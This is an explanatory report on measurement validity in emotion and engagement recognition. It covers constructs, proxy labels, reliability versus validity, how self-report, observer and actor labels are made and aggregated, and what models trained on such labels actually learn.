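# Measurement validity in emotion and engagement recognition: what a model learns when its training label is not the thing it is meant to measure

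## Constructs, labels and validity

Emotion recognition software estimates a person's emotional state from their face, voice, written words or bodily signals such as heart rate. Engagement recognition uses much the same methods in education to estimate how absorbed a student is in a lesson, usually from video. Nobody can observe another person's anger or engagement directly, so anyone who wants to measure either has to record something else and justify inferring the person's state from it. Measurement theory, the body of work in psychology and statistics on such inferences, provides the terms for judging whether they are justified.

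Suppose a webcam system shows a lecturer during an online lecture that one student is "82% engaged". The number could be the probability that a model assigns to the label "engaged", in which case a mildly interested student might get 82% and a fascinated one 70%. It could also be the share of the past minute's video frames that the model classified as engaged, an estimate of the score a panel of raters would have given, or a points total for facial expressions, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Real designs often resemble the points total. *AI Classroom Monitor*, a developer's project page, describes a small display for the teacher's desk whose engagement percentage comes from "aggregated facial emotions". *Engage AI* (2021), a system for live lectures during the COVID-19 pandemic, detects drowsiness and emotions such as happiness and neutrality, and combines them in a dashboard for the instructor.

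### From recordings to an accuracy figure

EngageNet, a current benchmark for engagement recognition, holds about 11,300 video clips of 127 people aged 18 to 37 using a web-based learning platform. Three experts independently gave each clip one of four labels, from "Not Engaged" to "Highly Engaged". *Vision Large Language Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) describes a split of 7,983 clips from 90 people for training, 1,071 clips from 11 people for checking progress, and 2,257 clips from the remaining 26 people for the final test. No one appears in more than one set, so a model cannot score well by memorising faces.

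In training, the model starts with arbitrary internal settings and guesses a label for each clip. An algorithm adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats until the errors level off. In *Labels and Emotions*, a history of how the psychology of emotion and machine learning came together, Campolo found this procedure already complete in a 1992 workshop report by the psychologist Paul Ekman and several computer scientists. After training, the developers run the model on the held-out test clips and publish its accuracy, the share of clips where its guess matches the experts' label.

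Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Efficient IoT Application for Real-Time Multi-Student Emotion Recognition*, took the same approach with cameras in three Vietnamese schools. Three annotators, drawn from teachers and educational psychologists with 20 hours of training in the categories, labelled each five-minute stretch of video by a written rule. If more than 60% of the visible students were speaking, raising hands or working in groups, the label was "active participation". If more than 60% were following the speaker or taking notes, it was "attentive listening". If more than 25% were inattentive, it was "disengaged". All other stretches were labelled "passive presence".

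The software instead sorted every detected face into one of seven classes (six emotions and neutral), multiplied the frequency of each class by a weight, and added up the results. The team took its starting weights from educational psychology and tuned them against the annotators' labels. The final score was smoothed over time and ran from 0 to 1. The system classed scores above 0.64 as active participation and scores of 0.58 or below as disengaged. A score of 0.82 would therefore fall in the same top band as 0.65, and would not be a percentage of anything. The output matched the annotators' labels 88% of the time, and the team published that figure as the system's accuracy in classifying engagement.

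### Constructs and measurement models

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, introduced the vocabulary of the quantitative social sciences to computer scientists who build systems like these. A construct is an abstraction, such as socioeconomic status, a defendant's risk of reoffending, or engagement, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can observe. A measurement model is the statistical model that links the construct to those observations. Researchers operationalise a construct by choosing such a link. In this report, a label is the recorded value that developers train a model to predict. It is a proxy label when it stands in for the construct but is not identical to it.

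Every measurement model makes assumptions, and the simplest models make the strongest ones. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a researcher who uses income to measure socioeconomic status. Treating recorded income as status assumes both that status equals true income and that true income equals recorded income. The first assumption fails for an artist with inherited wealth and tiny earnings, and the second fails when there is a payroll error. Similarly, a developer who treats expert labels as the truth about engagement assumes that each label equals the student's actual engagement.

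A more cautious developer would write *l* = *e* + *error* and hope that the errors are random and average zero. Averaging labels from more annotators would then bring the result closer to the true value. DAiSEE, an older benchmark of 9,068 ten-second clips, relies roughly on this assumption. *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-task Model* (2025) reports that ten annotators voted on every clip. But errors need not be random. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. Averaging over thousands of profiles would not remove that error or the difference between men and women. An annotator's error about engagement could likewise depend on the student, for instance if the student's resting expression looks bored.

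The model predicts a label that stands in for engagement, so its output is two steps away from the construct. Held-out accuracy measures only the second step, how well the predictions match the labels.

### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement across raters, items or occasions, while validity concerns whether the measurement is right. For example, ten people who measure the same child from the broken end of a ruler missing its first two centimetres could get readings that agree to the millimetre. Those readings would be reliable but not valid, because all of them would be two centimetres too high. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models as graders of text, treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity.

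The usual measure of label reliability is kappa, which corrects the agreement between raters for chance. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If two raters each call 80% of clips "engaged", they will agree on 68% of clips by chance (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of only 0.5.

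Nguyen and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for their experts' facial-emotion labels and 0.83 for the classroom labels. These high values show that trained people can apply the written rule in the same way, but not that the rule identifies engagement. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by maximally similar methods, and validity as the agreement between attempts by maximally different methods. The three annotators had the same training, watched the same video and used the same 60% threshold, so their methods were close to maximally similar and their agreement is evidence of reliability.

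Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described the same problem in expert judgement generally. Their example is a test for "compulsive rigidity" that a researcher checks against psychiatrists' ratings. One psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because he straightened a desk blotter. They remark that rigidity is not supposed to mean "social stimulus value to psychiatrists", and that unvalidated ratings have no better claim than the test to measure rigidity. Similarly, engagement is presumably not supposed to mean the impression a student makes on teachers.

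Consistency over time is harder to use as a check on emotion and engagement scores. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, computed from his pupils' test results, went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teaching skill does not change that much in a year, so the jump is evidence against the score. But emotion and engagement can change within minutes. If a student's engagement score swings within ten minutes, the score alone is not enough to tell whether the measurement is noisy or the student drifted off and came back.

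### Kinds of validity evidence

Construct validity is the extent to which evidence supports treating a score as a measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach divide that evidence into seven aspects and treat validity as a matter of degree. Face validity (whether scores look plausible) and hypothesis validity (whether scores support interesting hypotheses about the construct) matter less for emotion and engagement than the other five.

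**Content validity** is the extent to which the operationalisation covers the whole construct and nothing else. *Classroom Behavior Monitoring with YOLO An Empirical Study in Higher Education Settings* (2026) defines the label "Focusing" as looking at the board or the lecturer, or raising a hand. It counts eating and drinking as class participation, but not turning one's head to talk. An ordinary labelling scheme like this can fall short on content validity because it labels a student as focusing who looks at the board while thinking about dinner, but not one who turns to ask a neighbour about the last equation.

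*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two ways an assessment can fail to measure its construct. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment is too narrow to capture the whole construct, as when a measure of engagement misses silent thought. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. Messick's example is a history or science test written in needlessly difficult prose, which makes poor readers score lower than they should given their knowledge of the subject.

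The way the parts combine also has to make sense. In the Vietnamese system, anger, fear and disgust had starting weights of 0.8 to 0.9, happiness and surprise 0.6 to 0.7, and neutral faces 0.5. The team reasoned that negative emotions strongly affect learning, which may well be true. But a higher total meant a more engaged class, so with these weights a class of angry children would score as more engaged than a class of happy ones. The team later tuned the weights but, by its own account, kept to the principles behind them.

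**Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same construct. An engagement score might be compared with the student's own report or an observer's notes. Jacobs and Wallach add that the other measure must already have been shown to be valid. Two scores for the risk of reoffending that both rely on arrest records will agree with each other, but both will miss crimes that lead to no arrest. Chehbouni and colleagues object on these grounds to the practice of validating language-model graders by their correlation with human ratings, which are often inconsistent and have not been validated. Two camera systems trained on the same experts' labels would likewise agree with each other and share any errors in those labels.

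**Discriminant validity** is the absence of strong association with measures of different constructs. For engagement, the obvious construct to distinguish is happiness. In the Vietnamese classrooms, happy faces made up 65% of expressions during active participation and 10% during passive presence. The team interprets this as a link between engagement and positive feeling, but teachers could equally be calling noisy, laughing classes active. A score based on the frequency of happy faces can't help decide between these explanations, because it is associated with happiness by definition.

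**Predictive validity** is how well a score predicts relevant outcomes that did not go into it. For engagement, these might be later exam marks or whether the student finishes the course. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish this from "prediction" as machine-learning researchers use the word, which means matching labels on unseen clips. They also regard predictive validity as evidence of usefulness more than of meaning, with good reason. A webcam model that had learned to detect tidy, well-lit bedrooms might predict exam marks rather well without measuring engagement.

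Jacobs and Wallach treat the consequences of use as a separate kind of validity, consequential validity. Their example is the scores that many American school districts used to judge teachers by their pupils' test results. Some teachers lost their jobs over doubtful scores, and others began teaching to the test. Messick, who brought consequences into validity theory, did not want to make them a separate kind. He saw harm from an accurate score as a problem of social policy. In his view, harm counted against validity only if it arose because the assessment missed something relevant or let in something irrelevant. Reprimanding a student whose drooping eyelid lowers the engagement score would cause this second kind of harm.

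### The rule of Campbell and Fiske

Convergent and discriminant evidence are most informative together. Campbell and Fiske showed how to combine them in a single table of correlations. To build the table, a researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods. They mainly require that measures of the same trait by different methods correlate more strongly than measures of different traits.

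They divided this into four requirements. First, the correlation between measures of the same trait by two different methods should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, it should exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. Third, it should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Fourth, the pattern of correlations among the traits should be similar across methods.

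The comparison between different traits measured by the same method can be the most damaging to a claim of validity. Campbell and Fiske used data from 1934 on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, each measured by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The correlations between the two methods were 0.12 for honesty, 0.10 for poise and 0.16 for school drive. The ratings had respectable reliabilities, from 0.74 to 0.89, which would not have revealed the problem. They apparently captured mostly whether classmates thought well of the child. Campbell and Fiske called the result "almost total invalidity" and considered strong method effects typical of their field.

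Applying the rule to the webcam requires at least a second construct, such as happiness, and a second method, such as the student's own report. The camera's engagement score should correlate more with reported engagement than with the camera's happiness score. Some correlation between the two camera scores is legitimate, since engaged students may be happier. If the two camera scores correlate with each other but neither correlates with what students report, the most likely explanation is that they share a method.

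Campbell and Fiske also warn that independence between methods is a matter of degree. An observer who labels the video sees the same posture and smile that the camera recorded, so a student who is only being polite can cause the same error in both methods. A questionnaire filled in by the student is more independent of the video, although it has its own weaknesses.

### Categories, valence and arousal

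Engagement at least has a rough everyday meaning. Researchers do not agree on what kind of thing emotion is, and choosing a label format means assuming one of the competing views.

In one label format, the category, the model picks a single word from a short list, most often some version of Ekman's six: happiness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust and sadness. Campolo traces the list to experiments in which people in several countries saw photographs of faces, many of them posed, and chose one of six words for each. The design carried over to machine learning almost unchanged, with a photograph as input and a word from a fixed list as output. Campolo also describes a later reversal of the inference, in which people take a model's success at finding a pattern that matches the labels as evidence that the labels correspond to something real beneath the face.

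The other common format places an emotional state on continuous scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the state is. Arousal, which some papers call activation, is how activated or calm it is. Contentment is pleasant and calm, and sadness is usually unpleasant and low in arousal. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and highly activated, so valence and arousal alone barely separate them.

Because valence and arousal are continuous, researchers often score predictions of them with the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). It runs from −1 to 1 and, unlike ordinary correlation, penalises errors of scale and offset. It equals twice the covariance of the predicted and actual values, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference between their means. If a model's arousal estimates are always 0.2 higher than the raters' values, and those values have a standard deviation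 of 0.2, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.67. Like accuracy, the CCC measures how close predictions are to the recorded values, whoever supplied them.

### Is validity a judgement or a fact?

Psychologists also disagree about validity itself, and the disagreement matters most for a construct as disputed as emotion.

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume that test performance reflects. The construct gets its meaning from what they call a nomological network, the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable behaviour. Researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them against the scores. This process can start from a crude standard. People first judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the thermometer partly because it agreed with touch. Later they found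 that it was more regular than touch, physicists developed a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands, and touch was no longer the standard. An affect model could in principle replace its human labels as the standard in the same way, but agreement with those labels would be only the first step.

Messick extended this approach, defining validity as an "overall evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions based on scores. Validity is then a property of what a score means rather than of the test, and it can increase or decrease with new evidence.

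In *The concept of validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this view. They argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the measurement outcomes. On their account, validity does not depend on what anyone believes about the evidence. Correlations with other attributes, which were central to the older tradition, become secondary, and researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores.

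Two scientists might disagree about what anger is. One holds, with Ekman, that it is among a few inherited emotions with a characteristic facial expression. The other thinks that people interpret situations in ways shaped by culture, and that anger has no fixed facial expression. Cronbach and Meehl described how this kind of dispute affects validation, using aggressiveness as their example. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades one of them that a test works will persuade the other that it does not. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require whoever proposes a test to state the theory behind it, and a user who rejects that theory to validate the test again. On this view, an anger detector can be valid relative to a stated theory without anyone first settling what anger is.

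Messick's version of validity lets us judge a modest interpretation of a score separately from an ambitious one. Evidence may support reading a score as "observers would call this face angry" while giving little support to "this person is angry". This is useful in a field whose products are used in many settings, but it also lets a vendor evade criticism by defending the modest interpretation in a technical paper while using the ambitious one to market the product.

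For Borsboom and colleagues, by contrast, the validity of an anger detector is unknown until scientists resolve their disagreement about what anger is. If anger is a distinct state that moves facial muscles, a score that registers the movement could be a valid measure of it. If "anger" is a loose name for many states with no common nature, there may be no single attribute for the scores to measure, however well they correlate with other things. The practical weakness of this definition is that it sets no minimum for how much of the variation in scores the attribute must cause, so a test could satisfy both conditions and still be far too crude to use on any individual. A school choosing software needs to know how far a score can be off and for whom, and the older tradition has better tools for that.

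The causal question is still worth asking about the 82% on the screen. For that number to measure the student's state of mind, an unbroken chain of influence must connect the two, and in a trained system part of that chain runs through the people who produced the labels.

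## How labels for emotion and engagement are made

Labels may come from the participants themselves, from strangers who watch a recording, or sometimes from researchers who assign them before anyone has reacted to anything. These labels correspond to different constructs. Felt emotion is what a person experiences, perceived emotion is what an observer judges the person to be feeling or showing, and intended emotion is what a speaker or actor sets out to express, usually on instruction.

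| Source of the label | What it records | Closest construct |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary self-report | The person's answer about how they feel now | Felt emotion |
| Retrospective self-report | The person's answer about an earlier moment or period | Felt emotion, as remembered |
| Observer rating | The judgement of someone watching, listening or reading | Perceived emotion |
| Instruction to an actor | The emotion in the script or direction | Intended emotion |
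| Choice of stimulus | The emotion researchers expect a film clip or task to evoke | The stimulus's typical effect |

Observer ratings are the most common type of label. The survey *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* (2025) counted 13 datasets with observer labels and six that combine them with self-report. In a related field, *Empathy Detection from Text, Audiovisual, Audio or Physiological Signals* (2023) counted 30 datasets with third-party labels and 13 with self-report. Latif, Ali and colleagues point out in *AI-Based Emotion Recognition* (2022) that the label on a photograph of a face normally comes from an annotator, not the person photographed.

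### Asking the person

The most direct way to find out what someone feels is to ask them at the time. In ecological momentary assessment (EMA), people report their current state several times a day, typically by phone. *Support for the coverage EMA* explains that this shortens the gap between an experience and the report of it, which reduces memory errors. But a student prompted by her teacher has a reason to say she is interested, and if she was absorbed in a proof, the prompt has interrupted her. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* also warns that people who rate themselves repeatedly may change how they use the scale.

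The list of answers may also lack the right word. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of simulated customer-service conversations, both the participants and three outside annotators labelled the participants' messages. Participants occasionally chose "label not found", but the annotators never did. Apparently the annotators could always find a label that suited the message, even when its writer could not find one for what they felt.

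Researchers who do not want to interrupt people can ask them afterwards what they felt. For *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020), 32 students at a Korean university debated refugee policy in pairs for ten minutes while wearing sensors. After a 15-minute break, each student watched a video of themselves and rated their emotions for every five seconds of the debate. The team told them to report what they had felt, not what their faces showed, but acknowledged that people watching their own faces may judge themselves as an observer would. Head-mounted cameras had also recorded the debate from the students' viewpoint, but the team thought this footage contained too little information to help the students recall their emotions accurately.

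When people rate an experience from memory, some moments count more than others. *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes studies in which patients rated their pain every minute during a colonoscopy and later rated the whole procedure. The overall ratings depended strongly on the worst moment and the last moments. Similar effects appear when people recall a single day's fatigue or negative mood. People also tend to remember more emotion than they reported at the time, although *A Review of Explicit and Implicit Assumptions When Providing Personalized Feedback* notes that some studies find this only for positive emotion, only for negative emotion, or not at all. According to *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions*, as the original feeling fades, people infer how they felt from what they now think of the event. A student who has since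 failed the exam might therefore remember the lectures as duller than they seemed at the time.

### Observers, actors and film clips

An observer can judge emotion only from the recording or text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked 123 social media users to upload their own posts and mark the emotions in them, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people then labelled each of the 729 posts. For individual emotions, the kappa between the annotators' majority vote and the writer's own label ranged from 0 to 0.45. A panel of five language models agreed with the writers somewhat more than the human annotators did, but its kappas fell within the same range. Part of the problem was missing context, as many of the badly misread posts came from Reddit discussions and the annotators could not see the rest of the thread.

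These figures are an imperfect measure of the gap between perceived and felt emotion. The people who wrote the posts labeled the emotions they believed each post expressed, and some posts were up to a year old. Their labels may therefore be closer to what they remembered intending to express than to what they felt while writing. The customer-service study found similarly weak agreement between each annotator and the participants' own reports, with an average Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure of agreement) of about 0.21.

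When actors record the clips, researchers know the intended emotion because they chose it. In CREMA-D, a widely used collection of 7,442 clips, 91 actors spoke 12 sentences in various emotions. *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition* reports that listeners who heard only the audio recognised the intended emotion 40.9% of the time. A clip whose intended label is "fear" may well sound sad to most people. According to *Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Emotion Recognition, from Databases to Models*, the dataset's creators collected 223,260 ratings from 2,443 people, checked them against the intended labels and used agreement to select good samples. CREMA-D therefore has labels for both intended and perceived emotion, but neither label measures what the actors felt, since an actor can shout a line furiously while calm.

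Researchers can label a recording by its stimulus, without a rater. For example, they play a frightening film clip and label everyone's heart rate during it as "fear". The label is wrong for viewers who aren't frightened, perhaps because they have seen the film before or find it silly. For that reason, many datasets that use film clips also include viewers' own reports of what they felt. CLAS is an exception in the K-EmoCon team's comparison of datasets. It holds bodily signals from 64 people, and its labels come from the predefined categories of the stimuli and from participants' success at cognitive tasks.

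Labels based on the emotion a question is meant to bring out can be misleading. *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (Jaiswal, 2023), a dissertation, describes recordings of speakers answering some questions designed to bring out positive emotion and others designed to bring out negative emotion. Listeners who heard the answers in random order gave the two sets similar average valence scores, 5.11 and 5.40. Either the questions barely affected the speakers or listeners could not hear the effect. Labelling the recordings by question would have put the two sets in opposite classes.

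### What annotators see and hear

Even with the same annotators, the label depends on what they see. *Context-Aware Academic Emotion Dataset and Benchmark* (Zhao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAER, a dataset of videos of students in classrooms, libraries, laboratories and dormitories. In one example, a woman appears to be studying when the frame is cropped to her upper body, but the full frame shows that she is using her phone. Annotators who saw only the crop could all wrongly agree that she was engaged.

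Jaiswal found that adding laughter to speech clips also changed listeners' ratings of activation for 16% of the clips and of valence for 17%. Slowing the speech down changed valence ratings for 28%. Ordinary background noise rarely changed the ratings, even when it was loud.

Annotators also compare each clip with what they have just heard. In another of Jaiswal's experiments, eight crowd workers rated each short clip of speech, either in its original order or shuffled together with clips of other speakers. Their average ratings were closer to the speakers' own reports when the clips were in order. For speakers recorded in an unstressed period, the average difference was 1.82 points for activation and 1.20 for valence with shuffled clips, and 1.67 and 1.12 with ordered clips. These improvements were modest. The workers also disagreed slightly more with each other when they heard the clips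 in order, so a team that chose between the two designs by rater agreement would have picked the one whose labels were further from the speakers' reports.

The choice of categories also affects the labels. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, studied labels that three research assistants gave to 1,677 short passages of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The assistants could choose from eight emotions and write other words in a separate field. For one passage, one assistant chose anticipation and fear, while another chose none of the eight and wrote "pessimism" in the separate field. Without that field, her response would have looked like a missing answer.

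Raters also use the same list of emotions differently. Öhman and colleagues reanalysed GoEmotions, a large dataset of Reddit comments, and found that one rater chose nearly two more emotions per comment than others who labelled the same comments. Most raters chose close to the average number, but they differed in which emotions they treated as distinct. A rater might often combine joy with excitement but keep anger separate from annoyance.

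The length of a segment determines how much an annotator has to summarise. The K-EmoCon team chose five seconds because speakers' turns in an earlier dataset lasted about that long on average. In the Vietnamese classrooms, each label covered five minutes. For RAER, two teachers cut the recordings wherever a student's emotion noticeably changed, and the team kept only the middle 5 to 15 seconds of each piece. This gives annotators clear cases but removes the transitions, which a system running on live video cannot avoid.

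### Turning several ratings into one label

Annotators disagree even under good conditions. Öhman and Koufakou (2026) reported in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* that the two most active annotators of Hemingway passages chose the same first emotion for 42% of passages and shared at least one emotion for 62%. Most models need a single target for each item, so developers have to combine differing answers.

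**Majority vote** keeps the label that most annotators chose. Öhman and colleagues show how much this can hide, using two cases with three annotators. In the first, one annotator marks both fear and anticipation, another marks fear, and the third marks "no emotion". In the second, two annotators mark fear and the third marks anticipation. One annotator saw a mixture of emotions in the first case, while the annotators gave competing interpretations in the second. Majority vote gives "fear" for both. Developers can instead train on vote shares, but both cases give two thirds for fear and one third for anticipation. The shares would also be the same if the third annotator in the first case had left the item blank and the developer counted blanks as "no" for each emotion.

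Majority voting makes rare emotions even rarer in the final labels. For *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026), four people relabelled turns from several conversation datasets. They agreed less on rare emotions than on neutral and other common categories, so rare emotions are more likely to be outvoted. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) argues that differences in perception are not merely noise, so aggregation should include more of the raters' answers.

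Averaging suits numerical ratings, but it discards their spread. An average sadness rating of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3 could mean that all the annotators saw moderate sadness, or that half saw none and half saw a great deal.

**Weighting by estimated reliability** gives more influence to annotators who seem more accurate. The classic method is Dawid-Skene, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1979. It assumes that each item has one true label and that annotators make their errors independently of each other. The calculation usually starts from the majority vote:

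1. Treat the current labels as true and estimate, for each annotator, how often they give each answer to items of each true class.
2. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each class for every item. The probability of class *k* is proportional to the overall frequency of *k* multiplied by each annotator's probability of giving their actual answer if *k* were true.
3. Repeat both steps until the probabilities settle.

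Suppose "engaged" and "bored" are equally common, two annotators are each right 60% of the time, and a third is right 90% of the time. If the first two say "bored" and the third says "engaged", the odds in favour of "engaged" are (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.9/0.1) = 4. The method therefore gives "engaged" a probability of 80%, even though most of the annotators chose "bored".

An algorithm that weights annotators by their estimated accuracy works well when some of them are careless. But it has no access to the true labels, so it has to infer accuracy from patterns of agreement. If most annotators mistake a resting face for boredom, it will rate them as reliable and discount those who do not. It also treats a legitimate second reading as an error, because it allows each item only one true label.

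**Dropping disputed items** makes a dataset cleaner and raises its agreement figure. For RAER, about five annotators decided whether each clip showed an engaged or a distracted student, and about five others chose among enjoyment, neutrality, confusion, fatigue and distraction. Zhao and colleagues took the majority vote in each group and checked whether the two results matched, counting every label except distraction as engaged. The results matched for 93.5% of clips. The team kept only those 2,649 clips and calculated a kappa of 0.832 for their five-way labels. Because the kappa covers only the filtered clips, it doesn't measure how well people agree about students in general.

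The published figures imply that the team dropped about 180 clips. If the annotators had split three to two on every one of them, and the mix of labels was otherwise similar, the kappa before filtering would have been roughly 0.77. Agreement was therefore probably fairly good already, but the filter may have removed clips that reasonably fit more than one label. For example, one group could reasonably label a student who is nodding off "distracted" and the other "fatigued". Under RAER's rule, those labels count as inconsistent even if both groups saw the same thing.

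Filtering can have a larger effect. One of the Hemingway readers labelled only 184 passages. On those passages, agreement between the other two readers rose from 0.38 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, although nobody had selected the passages for agreement. Öhman and colleagues therefore warn against treating the higher figure as a correction of the lower one. They recommend that datasets keep each annotator's original answers so that later users can aggregate them differently.

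### When positive and negative cancel

Averaging can also change a conclusion when no human raters are involved. *Robust to Which Measure?* (Kim, 2026) describes an analysis of whether more complex narratives are also more emotionally intense, based on 351,734 posts from a Reddit forum about relationships.

In *ANEST narrative–affect dataset (ANAD v1)*, Kim (2026) calculated a raw complexity score by adding 0.1 times the variance of sentence lengths, the number of transition words such as "but" and "because", and 1.5 times the number of phrases such as "I realized" that signal a reinterpretation. Kim then rescaled the score to a 0–10 scale. The emotion scores come from VADER, a rule-based program that rates the sentiment of a text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

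Kim then compared three ways of combining the scores of a post's sentences. The first averages the scores and then drops the sign of the result, so positive and negative sentences can cancel. The second, mean absolute valence, drops the signs before averaging. The third, root-mean-square valence, squares the scores, averages them and takes the square root, which gives extra weight to strongly emotional sentences. A post with four sentences scored 0.8, −0.8, 0 and 0 would get 0 from the first method, 0.4 from the second and 0.57 from the third.

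| Measure of emotional intensity | Correlation with complexity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Size of net valence | −0.061 | 0.37% |
| Mean absolute valence | 0.186 | 3.47% |
| Root-mean-square valence | 0.220 | 4.85% |

A researcher using the first measure would conclude that complexity and intensity are almost unrelated, while one using either of the other two would conclude that complex narratives are slightly more intense. Kim stresses that even the larger correlations are small. The posts, complexity scores and sentence scores were the same throughout, so the difference comes only from how the sentence scores were combined.

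None of the three measures shows what the writers felt. Kim notes that VADER was designed for short social media posts and that nobody has independently validated it on long personal narratives. The posts also come from a single English-language forum. Length may explain part of the difference between the measures, because the complexity score counts words and phrases without dividing by length, and a longer post has more sentences whose scores can cancel out. In an earlier paper, *Narrative–affect discrepancy as a regulated degree of freedom in 351,734 relationship narratives* (2026), Kim sorted the same posts into types such as "strategic understatement", meaning intense emotion in a simple narrative. A post's type also depends on how intensity is calculated.

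Similarly, a student who is delighted for half a lesson and frustrated for the other half may have an average valence close to neutral, although she was never neutral.

### Is self-report the best standard for felt emotion?

Two students can watch a lecture with the same attentive expression while one follows it and the other thinks about a quarrel with a flatmate. Only the students know who is paying attention. In *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research*, Montag, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone in deep mourning who hides it behind a happy face. They suggest that the person in a recording should label it immediately. Adding observers would not help, because a successful disguise would fool them too, so researchers need information other than appearance to detect it.

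Self-report depends on introspection, and Montag and colleagues concede that some people are poor judges of their own feelings. *When All Else Fails, Listen to the Patient* goes further and cites Schopenhauer's remark that nobody can be both the subject and the object of accurate perception. On this view, researchers can reduce errors of memory by asking sooner, but even a report about the present contains an error that no study design can remove. People may also use scales differently, so that one student's "very bored" is another's "slightly bored". This is one reason *Datasets for Valence and Arousal Inference* considers observers more suitable for comparing different people. Researchers also cannot check a self-report directly. Li and colleagues suspected that some people had labelled their own posts carelessly, but kept those labels because they could not verify what the people felt.

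The review of empathy datasets leaves open whether self-report or third-party labels are better, citing one team that considers self-report more appropriate and another that found third-party labels potentially more robust. Robustness is a weak argument for third-party labels if the aim is to measure felt emotion, since observers can label a face consistently and still be wrong about what the person feels. The problems with introspection are a more serious objection to self-report, but they are a stronger reason to expect errors in it than to prefer a stranger's guess. The preference for self-report should weaken when people have a reason to lie, for instance if students know that their answers will affect their grades. If the aim is to measure how a speaker comes across to an audience, the audience's ratings are the better standard.

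Self-report could serve as a fallible first standard that better measures may one day correct, as thermometers corrected judgments of temperature by touch. Observer ratings can help correct it, but only if researchers collect them separately from the self-reports and do not merge the two into a single label.

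## What a model learns from a proxy label

Training only reduces a model's error against its labels, whether those labels come from the students themselves, from strangers or from the choice of a film clip. We can therefore work out what a flexible model will predict once it has plenty of data.

### The best predictor of a label

Let X be the input (a video clip, say), L the label and C the construct, here felt engagement. Models that output a number usually train with squared loss, so the penalty for each clip is the squared difference between L and the prediction. Suppose many clips give the model the same input, and their labels average 0.6. If the model predicts *a* for all of them, its average penalty is the variance of their labels plus (0.6 − *a*)². The variance doesn't depend on *a*, so the penalty is smallest when *a* is 0.6. The same argument applies to every input, so the best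 predictor is E[L|X], the expected label given the input.

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded label. If raters called 70% of the identical-looking clips "engaged" and the model gives that label a probability of *q*, the average penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. So the best predictor is P(L|X), the probability of each label given the input. If the lecturer's "82% engaged" is a model probability, it is at best the chance that a rater would have labeled such a clip "engaged".

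C appears in neither formula. A model can still track felt engagement, but only because felt engagement has some influence on the labels.

If the label L is the construct C plus an error, then E[L|X] = E[C|X] + E[error|X], where X is the video. Random errors, such as a rater clicking the wrong button, average zero over similar clips, so they disappear from the prediction as the data grow. But if raters mark down students whose mouths turn down at rest, the average error for those students is below zero, and the model can recognize them from the video. More data makes the model reproduce this kind of error more accurately, so a model trained on 50,000 clips would learn a pattern that one trained on 50 might miss.

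*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a paper on proxy labels in decision-making, distinguishes three patterns of label error. Uniform error is random noise added to the true value, and a model can learn to predict the true value despite it. Class-dependent error means raters misjudge one class more often than the other. If they miss 30% of engaged students and wrongly call 10% of bored students engaged, a student with probability *p* of being engaged gets the label "engaged" with probability 0.1 + 0.6*p*. A system that calls a student engaged when the predicted probability of that label exceeds 50% will therefore do so only if *p* is above 67%. Feature-dependent error varies with the person or the recording, as with the downturned mouths.

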